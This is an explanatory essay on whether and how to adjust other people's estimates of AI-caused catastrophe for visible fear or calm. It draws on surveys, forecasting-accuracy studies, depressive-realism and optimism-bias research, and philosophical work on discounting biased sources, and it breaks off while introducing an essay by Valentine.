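# Adjusting for emotional bias when weighing others' estimates of AI catastrophe

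## What is a reader weighing when others give estimates of AI catastrophe?

A catastrophe estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, or a comparable disaster, by some date. AI researchers, company executives and professional forecasters have all given estimates, which range from almost zero to near certainty. Some of these people are plainly frightened, while others show no concern at all. A reader who cannot work out the probability alone has to rely on their estimates, and so has to decide whether their visible emotion should change how much weight each estimate gets.

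Many people faced that decision at once in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large-scale stage of building a language model, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In posts that Zeteo collected in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that the staff were simply scared. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called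 the pace of development "frankly terrifying" and said he did not know his own probability of literal extinction.

Only one of these four people gave a number. Coxon's "could" is compatible with both 1% and 60%, and Thomas reported a feeling. Hubinger also claimed in his post that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on his mood when he wrote it.

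A source is the person or group whose estimate the reader is weighing. A distressed source shows fear, grief or despair about AI, and an untroubled source shows little or no concern. These labels describe only outward signs, and neither implies that the estimate is wrong.

### How far apart the estimates are

One of the largest sets of estimates comes from a 2023 survey of published machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Respondents gave the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the 1,321 human answers with those of AI models, whose median was 10%. The researchers' median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%, so a journalist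 could accurately report the survey as "5%" or as "16%". The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the panel's estimates from May and June 2026, which are much lower than most of the numbers in the news. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several individuals' estimates, including the extreme ones of AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and AMI Labs founder Yann LeCun. Neel Nanda and Alex Turner, researchers who have both worked at Google DeepMind, have also given estimates. The Jerusalem Post quoted Nanda in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and EconoTimes reported Turner's remarks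 at a summit in New Delhi in *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

| Source | Date of estimate | Estimate | By when | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | median 5%, mean 16.2% | no limit | extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | Kauk |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | Forecasting Research Institute |
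| Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | within a decade | all humans killed | Zeteo |
| Nanda | September 2026 | at least 10% | none given | extinction | The Jerusalem Post |
| Turner | October 2026 | one in three | within 10 years | humanity killed | EconoTimes |
| Yampolskiy | none given | 99.99% | none given | "doom", undefined | Scribner |
| LeCun | none given | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | none given | "doom", undefined | Scribner |

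### Matching the questions first

The right-hand columns of the table matter as much as the numbers, because the sources often answered different questions. A reader should check for this before asking whether fear pushed one estimate up or complacency pushed another down.

Estimates of AI catastrophe differ most in the outcome they describe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery, from existential risks, from which humanity never recovers its potential. A study of 272 experts, summarised by MIT Sloan, used a far lower threshold of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts put 18 of 24 risks above 10%, though these percentages overlap and should not be added together. The highest figure that Scribner charts from that research is 21.5%, for harm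 from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030, but it defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths. The seventyfold difference between these figures need not mean that one group is more pessimistic than the other. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the study of 272 experts but not in the panel's forecast.

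The definition of catastrophe can also change when an estimate is repeated. The Forecasting Research Institute describes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. In Scribner's account, Amodei gave 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome". Someone who read only the first version would think Amodei much more pessimistic than someone who read only the second.

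People who report an estimate can also get its date wrong. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" but a few lines later gave it as "by 2030". Hubinger's window runs to about 2036. Shendruk may have confused it with "the end of the decade", a phrase from the Coxon post that Hubinger was replying to. The six-year difference matters because the expert panel's figure rises almost sevenfold between 2030 and 2050.

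People tend to drop the conditions attached to an estimate when they repeat it. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if someone builds it without more robust alignment. Axios quoted him in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His statement is alarming, but nobody can turn it into an estimate of catastrophe without knowing how likely that condition is. Turner also attached a condition to his estimate of one in three: "It depends on what we do next." *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, points out that a high p(doom) can mean either that the world can't prevent disaster or that it can but won't. These two beliefs would probably come with different emotions.

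Answers to some survey questions can be mistaken for probability estimates. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is a policy preference, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% could share it with someone who puts it at 50%.

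Wording matters even within one survey. AI Impacts asked about extinction or something like it in four versions, and its *FAQ* gives a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. One of the 5% versions set a limit of 100 years, so either most respondents think the danger falls within that period or they paid little attention to the limit. In the group's previous survey, according to Grace (2022), *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, respondents gave a median of 5% for AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment by any route, and 10% for the same outcome through human inability to control AI. The second event is part of the first and cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the doubling has to come from the wording or from chance. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic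 Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that the 2023 questions assume someone will build high-level machine intelligence. The general question that produced the 5% refers only to "future AI advances", so his objection applies more strongly to other parts of the survey.

Comparing estimates on the same question sometimes reveals a larger disagreement. Hubinger gives more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by about 2036. He must therefore give at least that chance to AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, since the first outcome includes the second. The expert panel gives the second outcome 2%. The two sources therefore differ by at least a factor of five on the panel's question, and their different definitions made the gap look smaller.

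Some of that gap may come from different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive. In April and May 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work). If that happens, the median date is 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Together, these figures imply a 40% chance by 2050. If nearly all of the panel's 2% comes from cases where such AI arrives by then, the risk in those cases is about 5%. This arithmetic is rough because it combines medians from two different rounds, but it shows how people who largely agree about a technology's danger can give very different ten-year figures because they disagree about when it will arrive.

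### Bias, noise and temperament

When two sources answer the same question differently, at least one is in error. The error may include bias, which pushes consistently in one direction, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy, and noise, which varies without a consistent direction. Catastrophe estimates surely contain plenty of noise. The AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10% to 20% and told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". Axios notes that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. It makes little sense to look for an emotional cause when one person says 10% and another says 15%.

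Emotional bias is the part of an estimate's error that comes from the source's emotional state or temperament (a lasting tendency to expect good or bad outcomes) and pushes the estimate in one direction. A calm source can be as biased as a distressed one, in the opposite direction. The direct way to measure bias is to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, but there are no past cases of human extinction to count.

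A source's emotion may come from the subject, as when test results frighten a researcher, or from something unrelated, such as an illness or a sunny disposition. The estimate can also cause the emotion, since a person who calmly arrives at a 30% chance of catastrophe may well be distressed by it.

### Odds and log-odds

Correcting a probability takes some care with the scale. Taking five percentage points off a 10% estimate leaves 5%, but taking five points off a 2% estimate leaves −3%, which is meaningless. Odds avoid the problem. They compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not:

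odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 10% has odds of 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln(1/9) = −2.20. Log-odds are zero for an even chance, positive for anything more likely and negative for anything less likely. After any shift on this scale, the result still converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader believes fear has doubled a source's odds. To undo this, the reader subtracts ln 2, or 0.69, from the log-odds. The 10% estimate moves from −2.20 to −2.89, which is odds of 1 to 18, or a probability of 5.3%. The same subtraction takes 2% to 1.0% but Yampolskiy's 99.99% only to 99.98%, so a correction that roughly halves one source's probability can barely change another's. If the reader instead believes that calm has halved a source's odds, they add 0.69, and 2% becomes 3.9%.

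### Shifting, down-weighting and setting aside

A discount is any adjustment for suspected bias. The reader can shift the number, as above, leave it alone but give it less weight relative to other evidence, or set it aside and judge only the argument that came with it.

Shifting an estimate to correct for bias and giving it less weight can have opposite effects, though people tend to treat them as the same thing. A reader who starts at 30%, hears 10% from a frightened source, and averages the two equally on the log-odds scale gets 18%. If the reader first lowers the source's estimate to 5.3% to correct for fear, the average falls to 13%. If the reader instead cuts the source's weight from a half to a quarter, the average rises to 23%. The reader meant to guard against the source's fear but ends up more pessimistic, because the reader's own starting point now has more weight. Down-weighting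 is a sensible response to noise but a poor way to correct a bias with a known direction, and a reader who uses it for that is assuming that their own estimate is unbiased.

A reader who sets the number aside doesn't have to guess how biased anyone is. The reader can ask whether Anthropic really lacks a plan for aligning superintelligence, and whether that matters as much as Hubinger thinks, without deciding how frightened he is. LeCun's comparison with nuclear war can be judged the same way. But an estimate may draw on things the source knows and did not write down, which could be a lot for someone who works with unreleased models.

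## What do visible distress and visible calm reveal about accuracy?

Readers who discount an estimate for emotion start from something they have seen, such as a frightened post or an executive's relaxed interview. They usually infer at once both what the source feels and, from that feeling, that the estimate is wrong in a particular direction. Either inference can be mistaken. A relaxed executive may be hiding a justified fear, and an openly terrified researcher may have estimated the risk correctly.

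### What people show and what they feel

According to Coxon, the first step often fails inside AI companies. In one of the posts that Zeteo collected, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. As a former colleague, he could have heard them. But he named nobody, and the claim helped his case, since he was answering the suspicion that talk of extinction is a marketing stunt. Thomas, answering the same suspicion, offered to "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, but the offer proves little because nobody can take it up.

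In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many people at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Several employees of leading AI companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, whereas Coxon described executives who are afraid and hide it. Both accounts could be true of different executives. But an executive who hides fear well enough to fool journalists may also fool staff, so the employees' accounts are partly guesses.

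Mills's report can't show how common the fear is, because worried people have more reason than calm ones to talk to a reporter about safety. The insiders also disagreed: some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Their fears concern whether anyone can control and release particular models, which is a very different question from how likely extinction is by some date.

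Climate scientists have had a similar gap between manner and feeling for longer. *Keeping the heart a long way from the brain* (Head and Harada, 2017) found that the climate scientists it studied emphasised dispassion, suppressed painful emotions, made jokes and switched off from work. The suppression helped them carry on. Anyone who judged these scientists by their manner would have thought them less worried than they were.

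Some people look calm because they are calm, even though they believe the danger is serious. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described his own experience of this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He first heard of the risk in 2013, read the main book on it and found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but the risk did not feel real to him. When he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, how to picture an AI killing people, the answer was "whirling knives". He met many others who were convinced intellectually but still had a gut expectation that normal life would go on.

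Carlsmith at first treated his gut feeling of doubt as evidence that the argument might be wrong. He came to trust his gut less because it kept reacting to things he had already predicted. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet felt a jolt when he used the new ones. In April 2023 he read about an experiment in which 25 AI agents lived in a simulated town, and felt more inclined to believe that he himself lived in a simulation. Months earlier, a friend had told him such experiments were coming and he had agreed, but his gut feeling hadn't taken that into account. He still thinks gut feelings can be a useful signal, and he advises extra caution towards anyone who urges people to ignore theirs.

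His essay also offers a way to test a calm source's estimate without working out what the source feels. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, because otherwise they should change it now. So if today's probability is p, the chance of it ever reaching k times p is at most 1/k. Suppose a source gives 1% but admits to a 20% chance of being at 10% once much stronger models appear. That possibility alone contributes 2% to the average, twice the stated figure, so the source's beliefs are inconsistent.

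Some increase in worry is legitimate. A source who gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence will arrive, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does, has an overall estimate of 4% today and should raise it to 5% when it arrives. Raising it from 4% to 40% at that point would require evidence beyond the arrival itself.

The same reasoning applies to sudden distress. Mills writes that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at both companies. Researchers who had not expected such progress learned something and should change their estimates, but for those who had forecast it for years, perhaps only their feelings have changed. An outsider can sometimes tell which is the case by looking up a researcher's earlier predictions.

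### Possible causes of calm and distress

The same outward sign can have several causes, and they have different implications for the estimate.

| Display | Possible cause | What this would imply about the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | The source thinks the risk is low | Nothing: the calm follows from the estimate |
| Calm | Optimistic temperament | It may be too low |
| Calm | Professional manner | Nothing, unless the manner also affects the number |
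| Calm | Commercial interest | The public figure may be lower than the private one |
| Calm | The source accepts the argument but doesn't feel it | Nothing if the number came from the argument; it may be too low if it came from the gut |
| Distress | The source thinks the risk is high | Nothing: the distress follows from the estimate |
| Distress | Anxious temperament | It may be too high |
| Distress | Exhaustion | It may be too high for now, and fall after a rest |
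| Distress | Activism | The public figure may be higher than the private one |

Several causes can operate at once, and the table simplifies some of them. For example, commercial interest could also encourage alarm, since a company may benefit if people think its product is immensely powerful. Coxon and Thomas were denying this marketing theory.

People who are visibly distressed or calm about AI catastrophe are most often reacting to their own estimate of the risk. A reader who lowers every estimate that comes with distress will therefore lower almost every high estimate, including the correct ones. Raising every estimate that comes with calm would likewise raise correct low estimates.

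### When a calm manner lowers the number

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that a professional manner can affect the number a scientist gives as well as the tone in which they give it. They propose that scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama" because they value dispassion and regard emotion as a threat to judgement. A dramatic result provokes emotion in the scientists who find it, which feels unprofessional, so they demand more evidence for it than they would for a dull one. An effort to avoid emotional bias could therefore produce a bias in the opposite direction.

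Their evidence comes from comparing old climate projections with what happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, told the team that for many climate scenarios scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures in the report. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist, said that each IPCC report had put too little emphasis on the extreme possibilities.

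The pattern is far from uniform. The IPCC's first report overestimated warming, and its next three roughly matched the temperatures that followed. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the available comparisons cover only a small share of climate projections. Other scientists reject the broader claim that their field badly underestimated climate change. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the climate researcher Alexis Berg wrote that projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The case for a least-drama bias is therefore reasonable for sea level and ice, but weak as a general rule about scientists. Even where projections were too low, poor models of ice sheets may explain more of the error than professional restraint does.

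One episode in the paper shows how easily people blame a failed forecast on emotion. In January 1992 NASA scientists measured very high levels of chlorine monoxide, which destroys ozone, in the Arctic stratosphere, and warned that a major ozone hole could open that spring. No hole appeared, because late winter was warmer than expected and the clouds on which the key reactions take place did not form. A Washington Times editorial called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic" and accused NASA staff of wanting a panic. The chemistry was sound, and after the unusually cold winter of 2010–11 an Arctic hole did open, comparable to those of some years in the Antarctic. The newspaper had judged the scientists' temperament from one missed forecast, which the weather explained. An unnamed NASA spokesman said that the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

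Alarmed wording can also be accurate. Brysse and colleagues cite work by the climatologist James Risbey, who compared climate researchers' use of words such as "catastrophic", "urgent" and "irreversible" with the findings those words described. He judged the words reasonable.

The least-drama tendency may not carry over to AI. Brysse and colleagues suspect that it is strongest in large groups that must agree on a report, but most well-known catastrophe estimates come from individuals speaking for themselves. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% does not look like an attempt to avoid drama. Coxon's remark was about how senior people phrase things in the press, and someone can phrase a 20% estimate soberly without lowering it. A reader who adds a few points to every sober-sounding estimate would be correcting for an effect that nobody has shown in AI estimates.

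### What forecasters' language reveals about their skill

The second step, from emotion to error, is easier to study because thousands of people have made forecasts, explained them in writing and then found out whether they were right. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) used 55,099 such forecasts by 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The forecasts answered yes-or-no questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would fire another intercontinental missile by a certain date.

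The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 5% forecast scores 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does. The researchers adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each question so that nobody could do well by choosing easy ones. They then compared the writing of the 500 most accurate forecasters with that of the 500 least accurate.

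To measure emotion, the team first tried a tool developed on film reviews, but it marked many sentences as negative that expressed no negative emotion. They switched to SO-CAL, a program that gives words positive or negative scores and adds them up for each text. They then dropped the plus or minus sign, so the measure captured only how strong the sentiment was. The best forecasters used weaker sentiment than the worst. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, and the result remained statistically significant after a correction for the 30 tests the team ran.

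The measure ignores whether emotional language is positive or negative, so the finding compares people who use strongly emotional language with people who use little of it. It gives no reason to trust a cheerful forecaster over a frightened one.

Zong and colleagues report no effect size for sentiment, but another of their results suggests that the effect is modest. They trained a simple statistical model to tell the top 500 forecasters from the bottom 500 using a group of features that included sentiment, readability and parts of speech. The model was right 59.3% of the time, against 50% for chance. This means its classification moves the odds that a forecaster belongs to the predicted group from even to about 1.5 to 1. Sentiment alone would presumably move the odds less, and the model only had to separate the two ends of the ranking, with the forecasters in between left out. With a second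 group of features, which included how often forecasters expressed uncertainty and quoted outside sources, accuracy reached 65.5%.

The team also studied 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts forecast companies' earnings. When they compared each analyst's better forecasts with the same analyst's worse ones, the less accurate notes contained more negative words. This may reflect the companies' circumstances rather than a fault in gloomy sources. The researchers measured error as a fraction of actual earnings, so errors became enormous when earnings were near zero. Struggling companies often have earnings near zero, and they also attract negative words. One analyst forecast earnings of $1.63 a share for the chemicals company Olin, which lost one cent a share, an error of 164 times the actual figure. That forecast was too optimistic, so a large error in this measure need not come from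 gloom.

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues set out partly to check the findings of Zong and colleagues on more data. They used forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. Their first study covered 27,507 explanations by 485 paid online workers, and their second covered 69,263 forecasts from a four-year tournament. They scored the explanations with a program that counts words by category. It produces more than 90 measures, but none of the nine they examined measures emotion. The closest is informal language, which includes emoticons and "haha". Superforecasters, people chosen for high accuracy in past tournaments, used more of it than others, probably because they were chatting with teammates. The two studies therefore neither confirm nor contradict Zong and colleagues' sentiment result.

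Two features of forecasters' written reasoning were better clues to accuracy. The first was the use of comparison classes, which means asking how often similar things have happened before. In the second study, it had a correlation of 0.32 with accuracy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On the North Korea question, for example, one forecaster wrote about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored, while another used a comparison class, noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The other feature was "dialectical complexity", the habit of weighing opposing considerations, which had a correlation of 0.28 with accuracy. In the first study the figures were lower, at 0.18 and 0.20. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

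Zong and colleagues found that skilled forecasters use more tentative words, such as "perhaps" and "seems". Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between tentative wording and skill in their first study, but only 0.03 in their second, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is a reason for caution about the sentiment result, which neither of their studies retested and which might hold up no better.

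These results may not carry over to AI catastrophe. In the first tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, questions stayed open for an average of 97 days, whereas catastrophe estimates cover decades. Few forecasters have a personal stake in whether the Democratic Republic of the Congo appoints a prime minister by July, so strong language about it may well be a sign of carelessness or partisanship. Strong language about one's own death is much less surprising. A program that scores words would also tend to rate any description of human extinction as negative, even a calm one. And as Karvetski and colleagues point out, tournament forecasters aim only for accuracy, while people in public debate often mix analysis with advocacy.

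The geopolitical data still give a weak reason to think that people who use very emotional language, cheerful or gloomy, are somewhat less skilled on average. That could justify giving both kinds of source slightly less weight, but not moving anyone's number up or down, because the data don't show whether their estimates tend to be too high or too low.

### Do sad people see more clearly?

A popular idea in psychology would suggest that distressed people judge more accurately. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave students a button and asked how much control it gave them over a light. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a review of this research on the forum LessWrong, reports a sample of 288, half of them mildly depressed. When the button did nothing, the students who were not depressed thought they had some control, and the depressed students came closer to the truth. Psychologists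 called this "depressive realism".

The task favors pessimists, since anyone inclined to answer "I have no control" will be right whenever there is none. *Illusions of causality*, a review that accepts the effect as well replicated, proposes that it arises because depression makes people more passive, not because they see more clearly. On this account, the depressed students had better data because they pressed the button less often and so had more chances to notice the light coming on by itself.

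Later work found a smaller effect. A 2012 meta-analysis by Michael Moore and David Fresco, quoted in the LessWrong review, combined 75 studies of 7,305 people and found a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. In studies with an objective standard of truth, the difference was only 0.03. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, a preregistered 2022 study, Dev, Moore and colleagues gave 246 online workers and 134 students a version of the button task and a test of overconfidence. They found no link between depressive symptoms and either illusory control or overconfidence. According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, people with more symptoms overestimated their control in one of the two samples. InsideHook adds that it is debatable whether the 2022 study counts as a direct replication of the 1979 one.

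Judging a button is in any case unlike predicting the future, and two studies of prediction found that people with more depressive symptoms were too pessimistic. Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006), in *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events*, asked 153 people for the probabilities of 40 events in their lives over the next 30 days, then checked which ones happened. PsyPost's *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* describes a similar study, in which 372 adults made monthly predictions about 20 good and 20 bad events.

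These events were personal, but the LessWrong review also describes a study of an impersonal subject, the 2010 football World Cup. Depressed forecasters were less accurate, mainly because their probabilities were further from how often such results usually occur, especially for rare results. This may be the most relevant finding for catastrophe estimates, as human extinction would be a very rare event. When the true probability is close to zero, an estimate can be too high by much more than it can be too low. But football has enough past results to calculate a base rate, while there is no agreed base rate for AI catastrophe.

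All of this research concerns depression, and a researcher can be frightened by AI without having any symptoms of depression. The studies give some reason to suspect pessimistic error in a source who expects the worst about everything, but they provide little evidence about a source whose distress is confined to one subject.

### Are calm people deluded?

The matching stereotype is that untroubled people are in denial, and its scientific support comes from research on optimism bias. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their chances of various events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated themselves more likely to have good experiences and less likely to have bad ones. Since a group can't be luckier than its own average, Weinstein concluded that they were too optimistic.

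Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that perfectly accurate people could produce the same pattern. Suppose that a disease will strike 5 people in 100, that everyone knows who they are, and that each person rates their own risk from −3 (far below average) to +3 (far above). The 95 who will stay healthy correctly answer −3, and the 5 who will fall ill correctly answer +3. The average is −2.7, so the group looks very optimistic even though every answer is correct. In percentages the answers would balance, because 95 people are 5 points below the average risk and 5 people are 95 points above it, but the scale records both differences as 3. This distortion is worst for rare misfortunes, which are also the events about which people seem most overoptimistic.

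The dispute matters less for AI than it might seem, because human extinction would kill everyone, so nobody can think it less likely to happen to them than to their classmates. An untroubled source could still be too optimistic by giving everyone too low a chance of disaster. Moore and Fresco's meta-analysis found a small positive bias both in people who were not depressed (0.29 standard deviations) and in people who were (0.14). But the studies behind these averages used very different tasks, including the button and the light, and there is no way to convert 0.29 standard deviations into a correction for a 2% estimate of catastrophe.

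The illusion of control may be a better guide to how a calm person could go wrong. According to *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, the illusion occurs mainly when people want the outcome and it happens often. Engineers whose models usually behave well after safety training are in a similar position. The training may well be the cause, but an engineer who is calm because of these results should be able to say how the models behaved without the training. The passive students made that kind of comparison by leaving the button alone. A campaigner who believes that public alarm keeps AI companies careful likewise needs evidence of how the companies behave without it.

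## When does a source's emotion justify a discount, and how large should it be?

Suppose a frightened safety researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and a relaxed engineer puts it at 0.1%. A reader whose own estimate is about 5% may want to dismiss the researcher as panicking and the engineer as complacent. Whether that is fair depends on whether the reader is judging an argument or just a number.

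### Checking an argument and trusting a number

People commit the genetic fallacy when they accept or reject a claim because of where it came from, without examining its merits. In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis coined the mocking name "Bulverism" for a common version, in which someone assumes that an opponent is wrong and then explains what made them so foolish. He named it after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who got the idea at age five when he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he said so only because he was a man.

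Lewis thought that people should check an argument before considering the motives behind it. If a man does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank, others have to check his sums, rather than study his psychology, to find out whether this is wishful thinking. His wishes matter only if the sums are wrong, when they may help to explain the mistake. Lewis also noticed that both sides of any dispute can dismiss each other's views by citing motives, as Bulver does. Without discussing AI itself, one person can say "You only think we're doomed because you're anxious", and the other can reply "You only think we're safe because you can't face dying".

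The bank example works because the accounts can be checked. If the man instead gave his balance over the phone and had no papers to show, the listener would have only his word for it. It would then matter a good deal whether he usually remembers having more money than he has, so taking his optimism into account would not be a fallacy.

Catastrophe estimates often come with an argument. A frightened researcher may argue that nobody knows how to verify the aims of a system more capable than its makers, and then put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. A reader can examine the argument, and the researcher's fear has no bearing on whether it is sound. But the 50% doesn't follow from the argument, so the reader has to take it on trust, and the fear might matter there. The same goes for an engineer who argues that safety training has worked so far and then says 0.1%.

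Outsiders also have to take some premises on trust, such as the researcher's claim that an unreleased model behaved alarmingly in tests. Emotion can also affect which arguments people think of. A frightened person may list five real bad signs and forget three good ones. Checking the list won't reveal what is missing, so the reader has to look for the best case on the other side, and should do the same for the cheerful engineer's arguments.

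### Ballantyne's conditions

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Nathan Ballantyne (2015) examines when people may discount someone's word because of bias. In one of his examples, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick talked at length about politics and never agreed. Putnam did not change his views. He concluded that a "complex of emotions and judgments" kept Nozick from seeing certain things, but Nozick could have said the same about him.

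Ballantyne treats bias as a tendency to form inaccurate or unreasonable views on a particular question. A biased person can still be right about it, but they run a real risk of error. He considers four ways to conclude that someone has such a tendency:

- **Dogmatic dismissal.** I am right, so an equally informed and able person who disagrees must be biased. Ballantyne rejects this because it would let people ignore every disagreement, even with those who know more than they do.
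- **Ignoring compelling evidence.** The other person has seen overwhelming evidence and still disagrees, like members of the Flat Earth Society who know the photographs from space. Few disputes are so one-sided, and the dispute about AI catastrophe isn't one of them.
- **Clearing oneself.** I am unbiased, so the bias must be on the other side. Ballantyne doubts that this often works, because people are bad at noticing their own biases.
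- **Pointing to a biasing factor.** Something that usually distorts this kind of judgement is present in this person.

Only the last is much use to someone weighing catastrophe estimates. Ballantyne illustrates it with a case from the philosopher David Christensen. After a high-school music contest, you are sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel, but the man beside you says the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can now discount his opinion for a reason independent of your own view of the playing. But if he also judges such contests for a living and is trained to avoid favouritism, you may have to listen to him after all. Ballantyne calls something that counteracts a bias an "enlightening" factor.

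The reader therefore needs good reason to believe four things:

1. The factor tends to bias judgements on this question.
2. The factor is present in this person's judgement.
3. The reader knows of no enlightening factor that counteracts it.
4. The reader has searched properly for one.

The factor must not affect the reader as well, or the argument discredits both sides.

Fatherhood easily passes the first test, but fear of AI doesn't, because nobody has shown that it raises people's estimates of AI catastrophe or that being at ease lowers them. The research on depression and optimism doesn't show either effect.

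A display of emotion isn't enough to meet the second condition. People tend to attribute others' behavior to character and overlook circumstances. In Ballantyne's example, onlookers decide that a cyclist who crashes is reckless, when he may be a good rider who was late for an appointment. A researcher's tears or an engineer's jokes may likewise reflect the day's events more than temperament.

Enlightening factors for the researcher could include a record of accurate forecasts, or having lowered the estimate in response to good news. For the engineer, they could include a serious attempt to work out how a catastrophe might happen. Ballantyne says people seldom look for such factors in those who disagree with them, because they expect to find bias and search for that. A reader who sees that the researcher is frightened and looks no further satisfies the third condition through ignorance and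 fails the fourth.

Knowing more about bias won't necessarily help. The LessWrong essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* describes people who used what they had learned about biases to attack anything they didn't like. Someone who has read about both depression and optimism can use one or the other to object to any estimate that differs from their own.

Neither the researcher nor the engineer meets the conditions on emotion alone. Ballantyne concludes from cases like this that people who can't justify discounting those who disagree with them should be less confident in their own views. Here that means taking both the 50% and the 0.1% estimates more seriously than the reader wanted to. But the conditions are a demanding test for concluding that a source is probably biased, and a reader who only suspects bias can still make a partial adjustment.

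### Does distress drive the talk of doom?

*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) offers a reason to think that the first condition holds for distressed sources. In 2011 Valentine joined the rationalist community, which is centred on LessWrong and has worried about AI for two decades. The essay begins with his parents, who heard in their youth that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation before the 21st century. When people later worried about the Mayan calendar and 2012, his parents' reaction was "This again." His father's theory was that people suppress the fear of their own death, which then affects how they see the world, so that a plausible concern turns into an existential crisis.

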